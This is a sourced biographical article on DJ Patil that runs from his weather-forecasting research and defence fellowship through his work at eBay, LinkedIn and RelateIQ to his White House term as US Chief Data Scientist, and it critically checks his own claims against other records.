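# DJ Patil: A Career in Mathematics, Technology Companies and Government

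## Weather research and defence work, 1996–2006

DJ Patil (born 1974) is an American applied mathematician who became the first US Chief Data Scientist, a White House post he held from February 2015 to January 2017. He began in weather research at the University of Maryland, where he earned a doctorate in 2001 and stayed until 2006. He also worked at the Department of Defense in 2004 and 2005. He then worked at eBay (2006–2008) and led the data teams at LinkedIn, the professional networking site (2008–2011). Before joining the White House, he had a residency at the venture capital firm Greylock and was head of product at RelateIQ, a software start-up. Since 2017 he has worked in health insurance and venture capital, and he still advises the Defense Department, which gave him a medal for his work under President Obama.

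Many of these dates come from Patil himself. The fullest list is in his LinkedIn résumé, *DJ Patil*, of which Congress holds a copy from early 2020. Long passages in the same words appear in *DJ Patil*, a biography on the site of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Defense Department on science and technology. In both, for example, he is described as co-chairing "a major review of US efforts to prevent bioweapons proliferation". Agreement between the two therefore doesn't confirm a claim. This hardly matters for the weather research, because the papers exist and other people have written about them, but it matters more for the defence work.

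### From De Anza College to Maryland

According to his Defense Science Board biography, Patil "barely graduated from high school because of his math grades". He finished at the bottom of his class, according to BYU Speeches' *DJ Patil*, a profile accompanying his 2018 lecture at Brigham Young University, and went to De Anza College, a two-year college in Cupertino, California. He understood nothing of his first calculus lecture there and decided to start studying seriously. He moved to the University of California, San Diego, earned a mathematics degree in 1996, and entered the doctoral programme in applied mathematics at Maryland the same year.

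In his résumé, Patil dates his Maryland research post, which carried the rank of assistant professor, from September 1996. That cannot be quite right, or at least it combines the post with his time as a graduate student, since he was working on his PhD until 2001. The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator called him a graduate student in its article on the research that established his reputation in the field.

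### The forecasting problem

A computer weather forecast starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid covering the whole atmosphere at one moment. Nobody can measure all of these values. Patil told Ocean Navigator that weather stations cover the United States well but that Africa has very few, and over the oceans the gaps are larger still. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, in which they use new readings to correct a short forecast made from the previous estimate, giving them an estimate of the present.

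Some error always remains. The atmosphere follows fixed physical rules, but it is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Patil put the theoretical limit of forecasting at about two weeks. Since 1992 the US National Weather Service has dealt with this by running an ensemble, a main forecast plus several others from slightly altered starting points. Forecasters can be fairly confident where the runs stay together, and less so where they spread apart because something in the weather is amplifying small errors.

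The Maryland group wanted to know what those growing errors look like. Its main tool was "breeding", which Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay had developed in the early 1990s, before Patil became involved. Kalnay, a meteorologist, later joined the Maryland faculty. Kalnay, Corazza and Cai describe the method in *Are Bred Vectors the Same as Lyapunov Vectors?* Researchers add a small arbitrary disturbance to the model's current state, run the model forward from both the disturbed and undisturbed states, and subtract one result from the other. The difference will have grown, so they scale it back to its original size without altering its pattern, add it to the new undisturbed state, and repeat. After three to five days of simulated weather, the arbitrary starting pattern no longer affects the result. The remaining difference, called a bred vector, shows which errors the current weather amplifies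 fastest.

The forecaster has to choose the size of the disturbance, and that size determines which instabilities appear. Kalnay and colleagues report that disturbances of 1 to 10 metres in the height of a pressure surface, roughly the size of real errors, grew by a factor of about 1.5 a day. Disturbances of about a centimetre captured small-scale convection, mostly in the tropics, and grew ten times faster, but they level off while still too small to affect a forecast.

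### Counting the directions of error

Different starting disturbances yield different bred vectors. Patil's question was how different they really are.

Bred vectors look very different when compared over the whole globe, because a storm over North America and a storm over Australia develop independently. Kalnay and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary planet that has three separate stormy regions, each of which allows two shapes of error, with either sign. Two bred vectors can cover every case within one region, but the authors count (2 × 2)³ − 1 = 63 patterns for the whole planet. That count overstates the gap somewhat, since many of the 63 are combinations of others and six independent directions would be enough to build them all. Six is still three times the number needed for one region, and every further region adds to the difference.

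*Local Low Dimensionality of Atmospheric Dynamics*, published by Patil, Hunt and colleagues in *Physical Review Letters* in June 2001, compared bred vectors within small areas. The group used the National Weather Service's ensemble forecasts of the wind where the pressure is 500 millibars, about half its value at sea level. Around a grid point they drew a square roughly 1,100 kilometres on a side and took the north–south and east–west wind at 25 points, the centre and 24 neighbours, so a bred vector within the square was a column of 50 numbers. The weather service supplied its disturbances in pairs, one added and one subtracted. The group averaged each pair, which left five columns for every square, and scaled each column to length one.

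A standard operation of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, finds the perpendicular directions along which the five columns mostly lie and attaches a number to each, its singular value σ. The square of a singular value is the share of the columns' total squared length that falls along that direction. With five columns of length one, the squares always add up to five. The paper's new statistic, the bred-vector dimension ψ, is the sum of the singular values, squared, divided by the sum of their squares:

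ψ = (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + σ₅²)

If the five errors point in perpendicular directions, the singular values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and ψ = 5²/5 = 5. If all five errors are identical, the only non-zero value is √5, and ψ = 5/5 = 1. If the values are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, the errors lie in a plane and an ordinary count of dimensions would give 2, but ψ = 3²/5 = 1.8 because one direction accounts for four fifths of the sum of squares. A fractional value is useful because real data nearly always contain a trace of every direction, so an ordinary count would give 5 almost everywhere.

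Low values were common. Patil and colleagues show one forecast with a large low-dimensional area over North America. In data from February to July, such areas had a clear vertical structure and tended to drift from west to east along fairly definite tracks. Kalnay and colleagues estimated that they covered about 20% of the atmosphere and typically lasted three to seven days.

The result received some press coverage. The American Institute of Physics news bulletin *Not All Chaos on the Weather Map Is Equal* (2001) called the low-dimensional areas "chaos hotspots" where extra observations would do most to reduce forecast errors. In Scientific American's *Chaotic 'Hotspots' May Help Weather Forecasting*, Patil explained that more readings do not improve the forecast in some places, and that the team wanted to find the places where they do. Physics Today's *All data on the weather map are not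 equal* (2001) said more cautiously that these regions "might be particularly important".

The caution was justified because every column has length one, so ψ measures whether the errors line up, not how large they are. Kalnay and colleagues observe that ψ is high in quiet regions with little error growth, which makes a link between low dimension and fast growth plausible, but the definition of ψ does not imply that link. Using only five vectors also limits ψ to at most 5, however complicated the weather is. In a simplified atmosphere, the local dimension settled only once there were 10 to 15 vectors. Patil and five co-authors then used larger ensembles in a conference paper the same year.

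### From the finding to a filter

The 2001 paper ends with a conjecture about data assimilation. If the errors in a region lie along two or three known directions, the true state of the atmosphere probably differs from the model's along those same directions, and the correction should follow them. The group wrote that the assimilation methods of the time ignored this.

Early support came from simulations by Matteo Corazza, Patil and others, which Kalnay and colleagues summarise. The simulations used a simplified model of the atmosphere, in which the researchers knew the true state. In most areas, the errors of the short forecast lay within 10 degrees of the space spanned by ten bred vectors. Adding that information to a standard assimilation method cut the variance of the remaining error by about 40% and took very little computation. However, a simplified model is an easier test than the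 real atmosphere.

The group then developed the idea into a full method, a version of the Kalman filter. The filter weighs a forecast against observations according to the uncertainty of each. Doing this exactly requires knowing how the error in every variable relates to the error in every other, and a global weather model has several million variables. Ensemble versions instead estimate those relations from a set of forecasts, typically 10 to 100.

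Ott, Hunt and colleagues, in *A Local Ensemble Kalman Filter for Atmospheric Data Assimilation*, made the estimate region by region, and they name the 2001 paper as their motivation. Their cycle runs as follows:

1. Run the ensemble forward to the time of the new observations.
2. Cut out a patch of the atmosphere around each grid point.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of the ensemble's spread in that patch.
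4. Correct the estimate along those directions, using the observations that fall inside the patch.
5. Join the local results into a new set of global states, and start again.

This makes the calculation much smaller. With five variables at 28 heights, a single column of air holds 140 numbers and a patch of five by five columns holds 3,500, but the correction uses a space with fewer dimensions than the ensemble has members. The patches do not affect one another during the correction, so many processors can work on them at once. Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz-96 model, a simplified system that behaves chaotically in space and time, and got accurate estimates with much less computing than a full global filter needs. They did not address errors in the forecast model itself, which a real weather service cannot ignore.

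Patil was first author of the 2001 paper, ahead of the mathematicians Brian Hunt and James Yorke, the physicist Edward Ott, and Kalnay. On the filter paper he was eighth of nine authors, and Ott was the corresponding author. A doctoral thesis by another of the nine, Zimin (2003), provides a small independent sign of Patil's place in the group. In it, Zimin thanks Patil for originally recommending Zimin's involvement. Patil writes in his résumé that he obtained more than $3 million in research funding, but at least one grant for Maryland's weather work had other leaders. The James S. McDonnell Foundation (JSMF) lists Hunt as project lead, with Istvan Szunyogh, in *Weather Forecasting, Complexity, and Chaos*, its record of a four-year award of $450,000.

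The idea spread further through a later version, the local ensemble transform Kalman filter, which Hunt, Kostelich and Szunyogh presented in *Efficient Data Assimilation for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2006). Patil was not an author of that paper. The new filter can produce the same estimates as the earlier one with less computation. They tested it with real observations on the weather service's global model, and the preliminary results compared favourably with those from the service's own method. In slides for a colloquium talk, Kalnay traces both filters to the low dimensionality that Patil and his co-authors found.

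### The claim of use by weather services

Patil goes further in his LinkedIn résumé, writing that the National Weather Service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts "now actively utilize this research".

The evidence suggests that neither the American nor the European weather service used the Maryland method while Patil was at the university. Hunt and colleagues described what the two services were running in December 2006, five months after he left. The American service used 3D-Var, which assumes the same typical pattern of forecast error every day, the assumption that the Maryland work set out to replace. The European centre used 4D-Var, which fits the model to twelve hours of observations but also starts from a constant error pattern. In *Chaos and Weather Prediction*, an undated note for the university's physics department, Ott expressed only the "hope that our ideas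 will be widely used".

Patil's own word is so far the only evidence for his claim of operational use, though the claim might hold in weaker senses. The European centre published the group's work in 2003 (Kalnay, *Data Assimilation via Local Ensemble Kalman Filtering*), but that does not show that the centre used the method. The American service did use bred vectors, but it began before Patil went to Maryland, so the credit belongs to Toth and Kalnay. Patil's "now" may also refer to some year between 2006 and 2020, which cannot be checked against a description written in 2006.

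### The Threat Anticipation Project

From September 2004 to December 2005, Patil worked at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Defense Department that works against weapons of mass destruction, while keeping his Maryland post. He was there on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science that places scientists in government. In the agency's Advanced Systems and Concepts Office, he led what his résumé calls the Threat Anticipation Project. According to BYU Speeches, the project aimed to anticipate terrorism, threats from weapons of mass destruction, state failure and human rights violations.

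*Computational Social Network Modeling of Terrorist Recruitment* (Berry, Ko and colleagues, 2004), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, credits the wider programme to Stephen Younger, a former director of the agency. The report came out a month after Patil arrived and already describes a model that Ed MacKerrow of Los Alamos National Laboratory was developing under the programme.

MacKerrow's model places thousands of simulated people on a map of the Middle East, with personal attributes and allegiances that match the region's demographics. They bargain over abstract goods such as allegiance, keep track of earlier bids, and adjust their behaviour in response. Grievances spread along social ties like an infection, and a person's level of grievance is the main measure of how likely they are to turn to terrorism. Each run produces several years of simulated history. MacKerrow wanted to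 explore why terrorist organisations arise, rather than predict where the next one will.

The other method was social network analysis, the study of who is connected to whom and what those links reveal. Berry and colleagues describe an example from outside the programme, in which Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University took data on twelve people connected with an embassy bombing and simulated removing one member at a time. Removing the best-connected man damaged the group less than removing a man with rare expertise, though neither loss crippled it. The example shows the method's appeal but also a limit, because the data came from an attack that had already happened.

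Patil's office paid for the Joint Threat Anticipation Center, a venture of the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, from 2004 to 2008. One of the centre's tasks was to build a repository of models and publications. The centre outlasted Patil's fellowship, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Joint research combines modeling and social research to anticipate terrorist threats* (2007) describes it as still working on long-term threats to the United States. The models and the centre do not show that anyone foresaw an actual event, and Patil claims no such success in his résumé. Berry and colleagues warn that their recruitment model cannot predict what particular individuals will do.

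The evidence for the rest of the fellowship comes from Patil's résumé and the Defense Science Board text, so it is in effect his own account. He lists himself as co-chair of an independent scientific review of the Biological Weapons Proliferation Prevention Program's cooperative research in the former Soviet Union outside Russia. The résumé's summary gives a narrower area, Central Asia. Programmes of this kind pay for peaceful joint research with scientists from the old Soviet weapons laboratories, partly to give those scientists less reason to sell what they know. Neither the résumé nor the Defense Science Board text covers the review's findings or whether they changed the programme.

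He also lists himself as co-director of the Iraqi Virtual Science Library, an online service that gave researchers in Iraq access to scientific journals, and as its co-founder in the summary. Both titles may be accurate, but neither shows how much of the work he did or how many Iraqi scientists used the library. Patil returned to Maryland full time at the end of 2005 and left for eBay in July 2006.

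## eBay, LinkedIn, Greylock and RelateIQ, 2006–2015

Patil had difficulty moving from weather research into the technology industry. Google and Yahoo turned him down, according to Quartz's *The origins of the job title "data scientist"*, and eBay hired him through a family contact without quite knowing what to do with him. He stayed just under two years.

### eBay and PayPal

eBay Inc. then owned several internet businesses besides its auction site, among them the payment service PayPal and the internet telephone service Skype. From July 2006 to September 2007 Patil was principal architect of a platform that connected them. It handled tasks the businesses had in common, such as managing users' identities, taking payments and passing messages from one service to another. In his LinkedIn résumé he writes that these systems ran in seven locations with 99.99% availability, which allows about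 53 minutes of downtime a year.

He also founded and led a group at PayPal called the Advanced Concepts Team. He credits it with four major products that saved $20 million in 2008, but he doesn't name the products or explain the calculation. He left that May, so a full-year total would include seven months after his departure.

The résumé also mentions eight patent applications filed during the eBay years. The titles he lists include one for a method of drawing a graph of relationships between people from their transactions and another for detecting fraud in real time. Such a graph can help expose fraud. If every payment counts as a link between two accounts, a ring of supposedly unrelated accounts that keep paying one another is much easier to see in the network than in a long list of payments. Patil had worked with the same kind of analysis at the Defense Department. The figures for availability,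 savings and patents come only from his résumé.

### The data group at LinkedIn

Patil worked at LinkedIn from May 2008 to March 2011 as head of data products, chief scientist and chief security officer. In O'Reilly's *A brief look at data science's past and future*, a writer who visited the new data team in 2008 while working on an early paper about big data technologies names Patil as its manager.

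Patil gives the fullest description of the group in *Building Data Science Teams* (2011), a short book that O'Reilly Media also put online as *Building data science teams* (2015). The group began with "1.5 engineers" and five analysts, who answered questions for everyone from the chief financial officer to the product managers. LinkedIn did not yet have a data warehouse, a central store of company data arranged for analysis.

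Patil was responsible for three kinds of work:

- **Data products.** These are features whose value to the user comes from analysed data, such as suggested contacts, suggested jobs and statistics on who has looked at a member's profile.
- **Business analysis.** The "decision sciences" team built company-wide dashboards and helped managers with strategy. A team of this kind might combine census figures with company data to decide which country to enter next.
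- **Security and fraud.** By his account, Patil began as the whole of this team and expanded it until it worked around the clock.

The 2011 book gives an example from security. A website records every visitor's internet address, but the address alone reveals little. An analyst can derive more informative facts from it, such as how many known offenders have used it, which country it belongs to, and whether it usually appears at that time of day. A statistical model can then use those facts to separate suspicious visitors from ordinary ones.

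Before deciding how to structure LinkedIn's data group, Patil asked technical staff at companies including Yahoo, eBay, Google and Facebook how their data groups worked. He found capable people who were discouraged because they would finish an analysis, only for a product manager to reply that it was interesting but not on the schedule. He therefore made LinkedIn's data group a product team, with its own designers, web developers, marketers and operations staff, so that it could build features and release them to members itself. This decision is Patil's clearest contribution as a manager at LinkedIn, though the evidence is again his own description.

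### People You May Know

The group's best-known feature suggests people a member probably knows but has not connected with. New members of a social network get little from it until they find contacts, and searching for them by name is slow. In *Data Jujitsu* (2012), his second short book for O'Reilly, Patil compares joining a network to looking for friends in a dark room.

The basic technique is "triangle closing". If Jane knows Mark and Mark knows Sally, then Jane and Sally have a good chance of knowing each other, and the chance rises with every further contact they share. Suppose Jane has three contacts, Mark, Priya and Tom, and the program has to rank three people she is not connected with:

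| Candidate | Contacts shared with Jane | Number shared | Candidate's total contacts | Shared contacts ÷ all contacts of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | Mark, Priya, Tom | 3 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Omar | Mark, Priya | 2 | 40 | 2/41 = 0.05 |
| Lee | Tom | 1 | 4 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

Ranking by the number of shared contacts puts Sally first, then Omar, then Lee. But Omar has 40 contacts, so he will share a few with almost anyone. To correct for this, the number of shared contacts can be divided by the number of different people either member of the pair knows, which moves Lee ahead of Omar. Patil does not give LinkedIn's actual formula, but he mentions that the team also used answers to questions one might ask a stranger at a party, such as where they live, where they studied and what they do.

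Doing this for a whole network is much harder. If a member has 200 contacts and each of them has 200, the program must check nearly 40,000 two-step routes, and it must repeat the work for every member. The team postponed that problem and ran a few simple database queries, then used an advertising slot to show each member the three people they were most likely to know. Clicking the advertisement opened the page for adding a contact. The names stayed the same each time a member saw the advertisement, which was good enough for a test. The engineers built a version for the full network only after the test succeeded.

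Patil calls the results "overwhelming" and adds that Facebook and other networks soon copied the feature. His account in *Data Jujitsu* supports the claim that the test persuaded LinkedIn to go ahead, but he gives no click rate, so the account can't show how much of the site's later growth came from the feature.

### Who built the products

Patil did not invent People You May Know, which he attributes in the 2011 book to an unnamed "experimental physicist". This is very probably Jonathan Goldman. According to OhmniLabs' short profile, *Jonathan Goldman*, he has a Stanford doctorate in physics and was one of LinkedIn's first data scientists, though the profile does not mention the feature. The feature may also be older than Patil's reorganisation, since he writes that making the group a product team led to "further development" of People You May Know but presents Skills and Career Explorer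 as new.

Other people have claims to those newer products. According to Common Crawl's *Pete Skomoroch*, Skomoroch invented Skills, which tracks members' abilities and what a given field requires. In a profile on the jobs site Wellfound, a senior data scientist who worked at LinkedIn in 2010 and 2011 lists Career Explorer, which shows possible career paths, and InMaps, which draws a member's whole network as an interactive picture. In his résumé, Patil lists People You May Know, Skills and InMaps among "our products" and mentions Career Explorer separately, as the reason for a high ranking in the magazine Fast Company. He also writes, "I can't emphasize enough how much this was a team effort."

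Patil explains that LinkedIn wrote its own data tools because its products could not grow without them. One of these tools, Kafka, collects streams of data from many sources, such as records of what members click on, and passes them on to databases and other programs. Patil credits Kafka and a data store called Voldemort to the "1.5 engineers" who were there at the start, but does not name them. Patil himself ran the group that needed the tools and, according to his résumé, led LinkedIn's adoption of Hadoop, a system for processing very large data sets on many computers at once.

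### Did Patil coin "data scientist"?

Outside LinkedIn, Patil is known largely for the job title "data scientist". In 2008 he began comparing notes with Jeff Hammerbacher, who ran the data group at Facebook, and both needed a name for the people they were hiring. They chose "data scientist" after considering several alternatives. They thought "business analyst" was too narrow and worried that "data analyst" would limit what people could do. "Research scientist" suggested someone in a laboratory whose work might take years to affect a product, if ever.

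Hammerbacher published his own explanation in 2009. In a passage quoted in *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* (Alvarado, 2023), a history of the term, he writes that Facebook created the role because one employee might write a data-processing program, test a hypothesis and present the results to colleagues on the same day. The passage does not mention Patil. According to a 2022 timeline from the University of Virginia, where Alvarado works, Hammerbacher was hiring people under the title in 2008. According to Nextgov's *The Origins of The Job Title 'Data Scientist'* (2018), a reprint of the Quartz article, a push from a human resources department helped to create the title.

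Patil has also given a later date for the story. In a video interview, *How did data science come about?*, he places it six to nine months before LinkedIn went public in 2011. That would mean 2010, when Hammerbacher's essay was already in print, so the earlier date is more likely to be right.

Neither man was the first to use the term "data scientist". Alvarado found job advertisements for data scientists in *New Scientist* from as early as 1992. The statistician C. F. Jeff Wu proposed the title for statisticians in a public lecture at the University of Michigan in 1997, as Wu (2022) recalls in *Data science in the age of uncertainties*. In 2005 the US National Science Board used it in *Long-Lived Digital Data Collections* for the specialists who look after scientific data and make different kinds of data comparable. The board wanted them to get proper credit for their work, including authorship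 of papers. In 2008 *The Times* of London quoted a "data scientist" at the British Antarctic Survey who wrote programs to help colleagues on a research ship find their measurements.

Patil seems to have made an honest mistake. He wrote in 2011 that he and Hammerbacher had been asking whether anyone had used the term "data scientist" before them and had found nobody. A year later, the claim appeared without that qualification in "Data Scientist: The Sexiest Job of the 21st Century", which he wrote with Thomas Davenport for *Harvard Business Review*. Journalists then repeated it. BigDATAwire's *U.S. Names First Chief Data Scientist* described him as "partially credited" with the title, while Science Friday's *10 Questions for the Nation's First Chief Data Scientist* presented the coinage as fact. These articles add no independent evidence.

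Alvarado calls the claim that Patil and Hammerbacher coined the term "obviously false" but accepts that they were apparently the first to use it in the social media industry. He thinks Hammerbacher probably picked it up from scientists. Hammerbacher had noticed that graduate students in many sciences were already doing this kind of work, and he hired one person from a bioinformatics laboratory.

Patil has a better claim to have helped turn the title into a profession. By Alvarado's figures, the frequency of "data scientist" in printed English barely changed between 2000 and 2008, then rose about 57-fold by 2012 and 193-fold by 2016. The *Harvard Business Review* article came out in the autumn of 2012, too late to explain most of the rise up to that year, though CIO's *Data scientist* reported two months later that it had attracted a lot of attention.

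Other people had been popularising the work since 2008. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said in an interview that year that statisticians would have the "sexy job" of the next decade, a phrase Davenport and Patil adapted for their title. The blogger Nathan Yau replied in 2009 that Varian was describing data scientists. O'Reilly promoted the field through conferences and publications, including Patil's. Patil contributed by hiring people as data scientists at a well-known company, writing down what they did, and giving other employers a reason to want them.

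### Greylock and the two books

Patil became data scientist in residence at the venture capital firm Greylock Partners in August 2011. He describes the post as a chance to think about his next project while helping other companies. He published both O'Reilly books during this residency, which ended in July 2013.

*Building Data Science Teams* is mainly about hiring. Patil advises employers to value curiosity and deep knowledge of some science over a computing degree. His own teams included an oceanographer who improved fraud detection and a neurosurgeon who was good at finding trends. He asks his team whether they would start a company with each candidate, whether the candidate could do something impressive within 90 days, and whether the candidate would be doing something "amazing" in four to six years, even at another company.

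Patil wants people who have already struggled with large amounts of messy data, and he cites his own weather research as an example. As a first-year graduate student, he needed forecast data that was scattered across many systems in awkward formats. He wrote a program that took over every computer in his department from one to eight in the morning to collect and clean it. The finished data set fitted into one computer's memory. Most of the effort had gone into preparing the data, which he argues is the real problem in data work.

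*Data Jujitsu* is about what such a team should build. Patil defines a data product as one that "facilitates an end goal through the use of data" and advises finding out whether anybody wants it before solving the hard technical part. Suppose LinkedIn wanted to recommend conferences. A full system might take more than 1,000 hours to build. But members list books on their profiles, library-style keywords describe those books, and event catalogues use keywords too. A programmer could match the two sets of keywords in a few days, show the results to a small group of members in an advertising slot, and see whether they clicked.

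One measure of a recommendation system is its precision, the share of its suggestions that are good. If LinkedIn shows a member ten jobs and nine are suitable, precision is 90%, but Patil found that the member remembers the unsuitable one. His remedy is to send the suggestions to the member's contacts and let them pass on the suitable ones. Their choices also provide data for improving the system.

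Patil attaches round numbers to some of his rules without offering measurements to support them. He estimates that fixing messy data after users have entered it costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as designing a form that prevents the mess. At a later talk, summarised in Coding VC's *Talk Summary*, he said that simple approaches beat clever ones nine times out of ten. His stories are more persuasive, especially the unflattering ones. In one, the team tested an early version of the page showing who had viewed a member's profile. It was full of detail, and nobody clicked on anything.

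Patil also admits in the book that most users of data products have realised "they're not the customer, they're the product". He treats this mostly as a matter of good design and recommends giving some of the data back to users, as LinkedIn does with profile views. That makes the exchange more useful to members, but it also brings them back to the site, where they generate more data. Alvarado connects such products with Shoshana Zuboff's argument that internet companies built their business on extracting records of people's behaviour.

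### Color Labs and RelateIQ

Some biographical summaries list Patil as chief product officer of Color Labs, a photo-sharing start-up, but his résumé omits the job. He left LinkedIn in March 2011 and dates his next post from July, so he could have worked at Color Labs for about four months at most.

Patil's résumé dates his job as vice president of product at RelateIQ from July 2011, so it overlaps with his entire time at Greylock. Under the same heading, he writes that he was one of the company's three original advisers, with Bob Cohn and Bill Campbell, from the first idea until the launch. Coding VC lists LinkedIn, Greylock and RelateIQ as successive jobs. Most likely he began advising RelateIQ in July 2011, became vice president later, perhaps when the Greylock residency ended, and listed both roles under the later title.

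RelateIQ made customer relationship management software, which companies use to track their customers, conversations and possible sales. It promoted its software as using data analysis to help staff decide what to do next, and its website advertised "The Beginning of Data Science in Decision Making". Patil led the product teams. *The Data Science Handbook*, a collection of interviews, credits the company's "novel data science technology" for its sale to Salesforce, a much larger maker of such software, but it does so in an admiring introduction to Patil's own interview.

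Salesforce bought RelateIQ in July 2014, according to BigDATAwire. Patil puts the price at about $400 million. He stayed until January 2015, the month before the White House announced his appointment.

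## US Chief Data Scientist, 2015–2017

The White House announced Patil's appointment as the first US Chief Data Scientist on 18 February 2015. His post was in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, and he also held a second new title there, Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Data Policy. He worked under Megan Smith, the Chief Technology Officer and a former Google executive, according to the Benton Institute's *The White House’s first chief data scientist is no stranger to Washington*.

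### The post and its powers

Two days after the announcement, Patil (2015), in *A Memo to the American People*, listed four duties:

- Set out how federal data could bring the public the greatest benefit.
- Create nationwide data policies, including services that agencies could share.
- Help agencies manage their data well and keep their databases going for the long term.
- Recruit data scientists into public service and keep them there.

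Patil's priorities were precision medicine, responsible use of data, and data products, an idea he had promoted at LinkedIn. He argued that publishing raw data is not always enough, since the zeros and ones behind an MRI scan mean nothing to a patient until a computer turns them into a picture.

Patil says he and President Obama agreed on a mission statement, to "responsibly unleash the power of data to benefit all Americans". He stressed the word "responsibly" in a 2016 keynote, which Computerworld covered in *White House to data scientists*. In Science Friday's *An Exit Interview With U.S. Chief Data Scientist DJ Patil* (2016), he said that being able to do something with data doesn't always mean one should.

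Patil was a deputy in an advisory office, and in his memo he mentions neither a budget of his own nor any power to give agencies orders. The most forceful rule he cites there is an executive order that made open, machine-readable data the default for government information. Obama had signed it in May 2013, almost two years before Patil arrived. Some journalists took the titles to mean more than they did. Computerworld's *White House has replaced its top IT leaders* suggested that they carried "immense power" over the direction of an $80 billion federal technology budget. Harris (2015), in *The White House has a plan to help society through data analysis*, placed the job in Obama's cabinet.

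Patil worked mostly by getting people to meet. He told Science Friday that his team had brought police chiefs, medical staff, technologists and activists together in a room at the White House. In FedScoop's *Obama's biggest achievement in tech*, he described the federal role in one programme as "an excuse in many ways, or an accelerant" for local agencies to talk to one another. This influence is hard to measure because the local agencies did the work, and some had started before the White House contacted them.

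### The Police Data Initiative

In December 2014, after the unrest over a police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, Obama created a task force on policing. It delivered its final report the following May, and many of its recommendations concerned data and technology. The White House responded that month with the Police Data Initiative, which Obama presented in Camden, New Jersey. Patil helped to launch the programme, but it was a joint project of two White House offices. Smith and Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council signed the announcement, *Launching the Police Data Initiative*. It refers to Patil only by title, as one of two officials whose fellows would help write a guide for police departments.

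Departments that joined promised to publish at least three datasets on their own conduct, such as stops, searches, uses of force and shootings by officers. Ordinary crime statistics did not count toward the three. The White House's *Building on the President's Call to Action to Leverage Open Data* required the records to be machine-readable and to cover individual incidents. A table with one row for each stop, giving its time, place and outcome, lets outsiders check whether officers search some groups more often than others, which they could not do from a yearly total.

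Many departments could not easily produce such a table. Camden's police used 41 separate computer systems that did not work together. Officers typed the same information several times, and analysts spent more time extracting data than studying it. A team of volunteer technologists spent two days there sketching a better system.

The initiative also included less public work on the "early warning systems" that many police forces use to identify officers who may need training or other help. There was little research on which signs predict trouble. Twelve departments agreed to share records with data scientists, and the University of Chicago assigned five fellows to work with three or four of the departments for 14 weeks.

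According to Science Friday, Patil noticed that a number of bad encounters with the public came just after an officer had handled a suicide or domestic violence call. That suggests giving officers time to recover before sending them out again. But the programme gave no figures, and a busy night could produce more of these calls and more bad encounters without one causing the other. The outside researchers, whose job was to look for such patterns, may also have found this one rather than Patil.

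Figures for the initiative's size differ mainly because it kept growing. The dated counts come from the White House's *Police Data Initiative 5 Month Update* (2015), a Voice of America report on the first anniversary, and Davis, Austin and Patil's *Growing Number of Communities are Using Data to Improve Policing*. Later figures come from the Open Government Partnership's *Build Safer Communities with Police Open Data*, an independent review.

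| Date | Jurisdictions | Residents | Datasets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 21 | not given | 101 promised | White House |
| October 2015 | 26 | not given | not given | White House |
| April 2016 | 53 | 41 million | over 90 released | Voice of America |
| June 2016 | 57 | about 40 million | 136 released | Open Government Partnership |
| Late 2016 | 129 | 44 million | over 170 released | Davis and colleagues |
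| September 2017 | 135 | not given | 295 released | Open Government Partnership |

Patil's résumé lists 130 participating police agencies, which fits the end of his term, while the 126 given in some biographies would fit the second half of 2016. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States joined, but several served big cities, and the participating agencies together covered about one American in seven. In his exit interview, Patil credited the initiative with 139 jurisdictions and more than 95 million people. He had almost certainly confused it with Data-Driven Justice, which had nearly the same figures that month.

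The Open Government Partnership's reviewers judged that the initiative had made a major difference to public access to information and a marginal one to public participation. They found data on force and police shootings especially valuable because so little existed. But some departments recorded an officer drawing a gun as a use of force and others did not, which undermines the comparisons between towns that Patil hoped residents would make. Some cities published only old incidents or certain types of incident. Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that readers might identify victims of domestic or sexual violence from the records. The reviewers also found little progress on tools to help departments extract their data, which Camden had struggled to do.

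The review covers openness but does not test whether publishing data increased trust in the police or reduced their use of force, which were the initiative's larger aims. The Justice Department's community policing office took over the programme in late 2016.

### Data-Driven Justice

In June 2016 the White House started a second programme, aimed at people who go in and out of local jails. About 11 million people pass through these jails each year at a cost of some $22 billion, according to the White House's *Call to Action*, and 64% of those in jail have a mental illness. A small number of them also turn up repeatedly in emergency rooms and homeless shelters. Each service keeps separate records, so its staff see only their own part of the problem.

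Patil described the remedy in his exit interview:

1. The county lists the people who keep returning to its jail.
2. It hands the list to the hospitals, which check it against their own patients under health privacy rules.
3. When one of these people next has a crisis, the emergency dispatcher can arrange treatment instead of a trip to jail.

Counties that joined also promised to train police and other responders to calm such situations. Their third commitment was to work towards tools that use past data to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, so that low-risk people could go home. On any given day, American jails held more than 450,000 people awaiting trial, nearly 63% of the local jail population, and some stayed only because they could not afford bail.

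The White House's best examples predate the programme, which started in 2016, so they cannot count as its results. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, 97 people with serious mental illness had used $13.7 million in services over four years, about $141,000 each. After the county trained its police and dispatchers, officers answered nearly 50,000 mental health calls in five years and made only 109 arrests. The jail population fell from over 7,000 to just over 4,700, and the county closed a jail, saving nearly $12 million a year. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, the jail population fell by 40% after the county began using a risk tool in 2014, with no rise in reported crime. These before-and-after figures are encouraging, but other changes may have contributed to them.

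A randomised trial in Johnson County, Kansas, tested the central idea more strictly. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) traces the project to Data Science for Social Good, the Chicago fellowship that also supplied the five police researchers. In *Identifying Frequent Users of Multiple Public Systems for More Effective Assistance*, the fellowship connects its work on such people with the White House programme.

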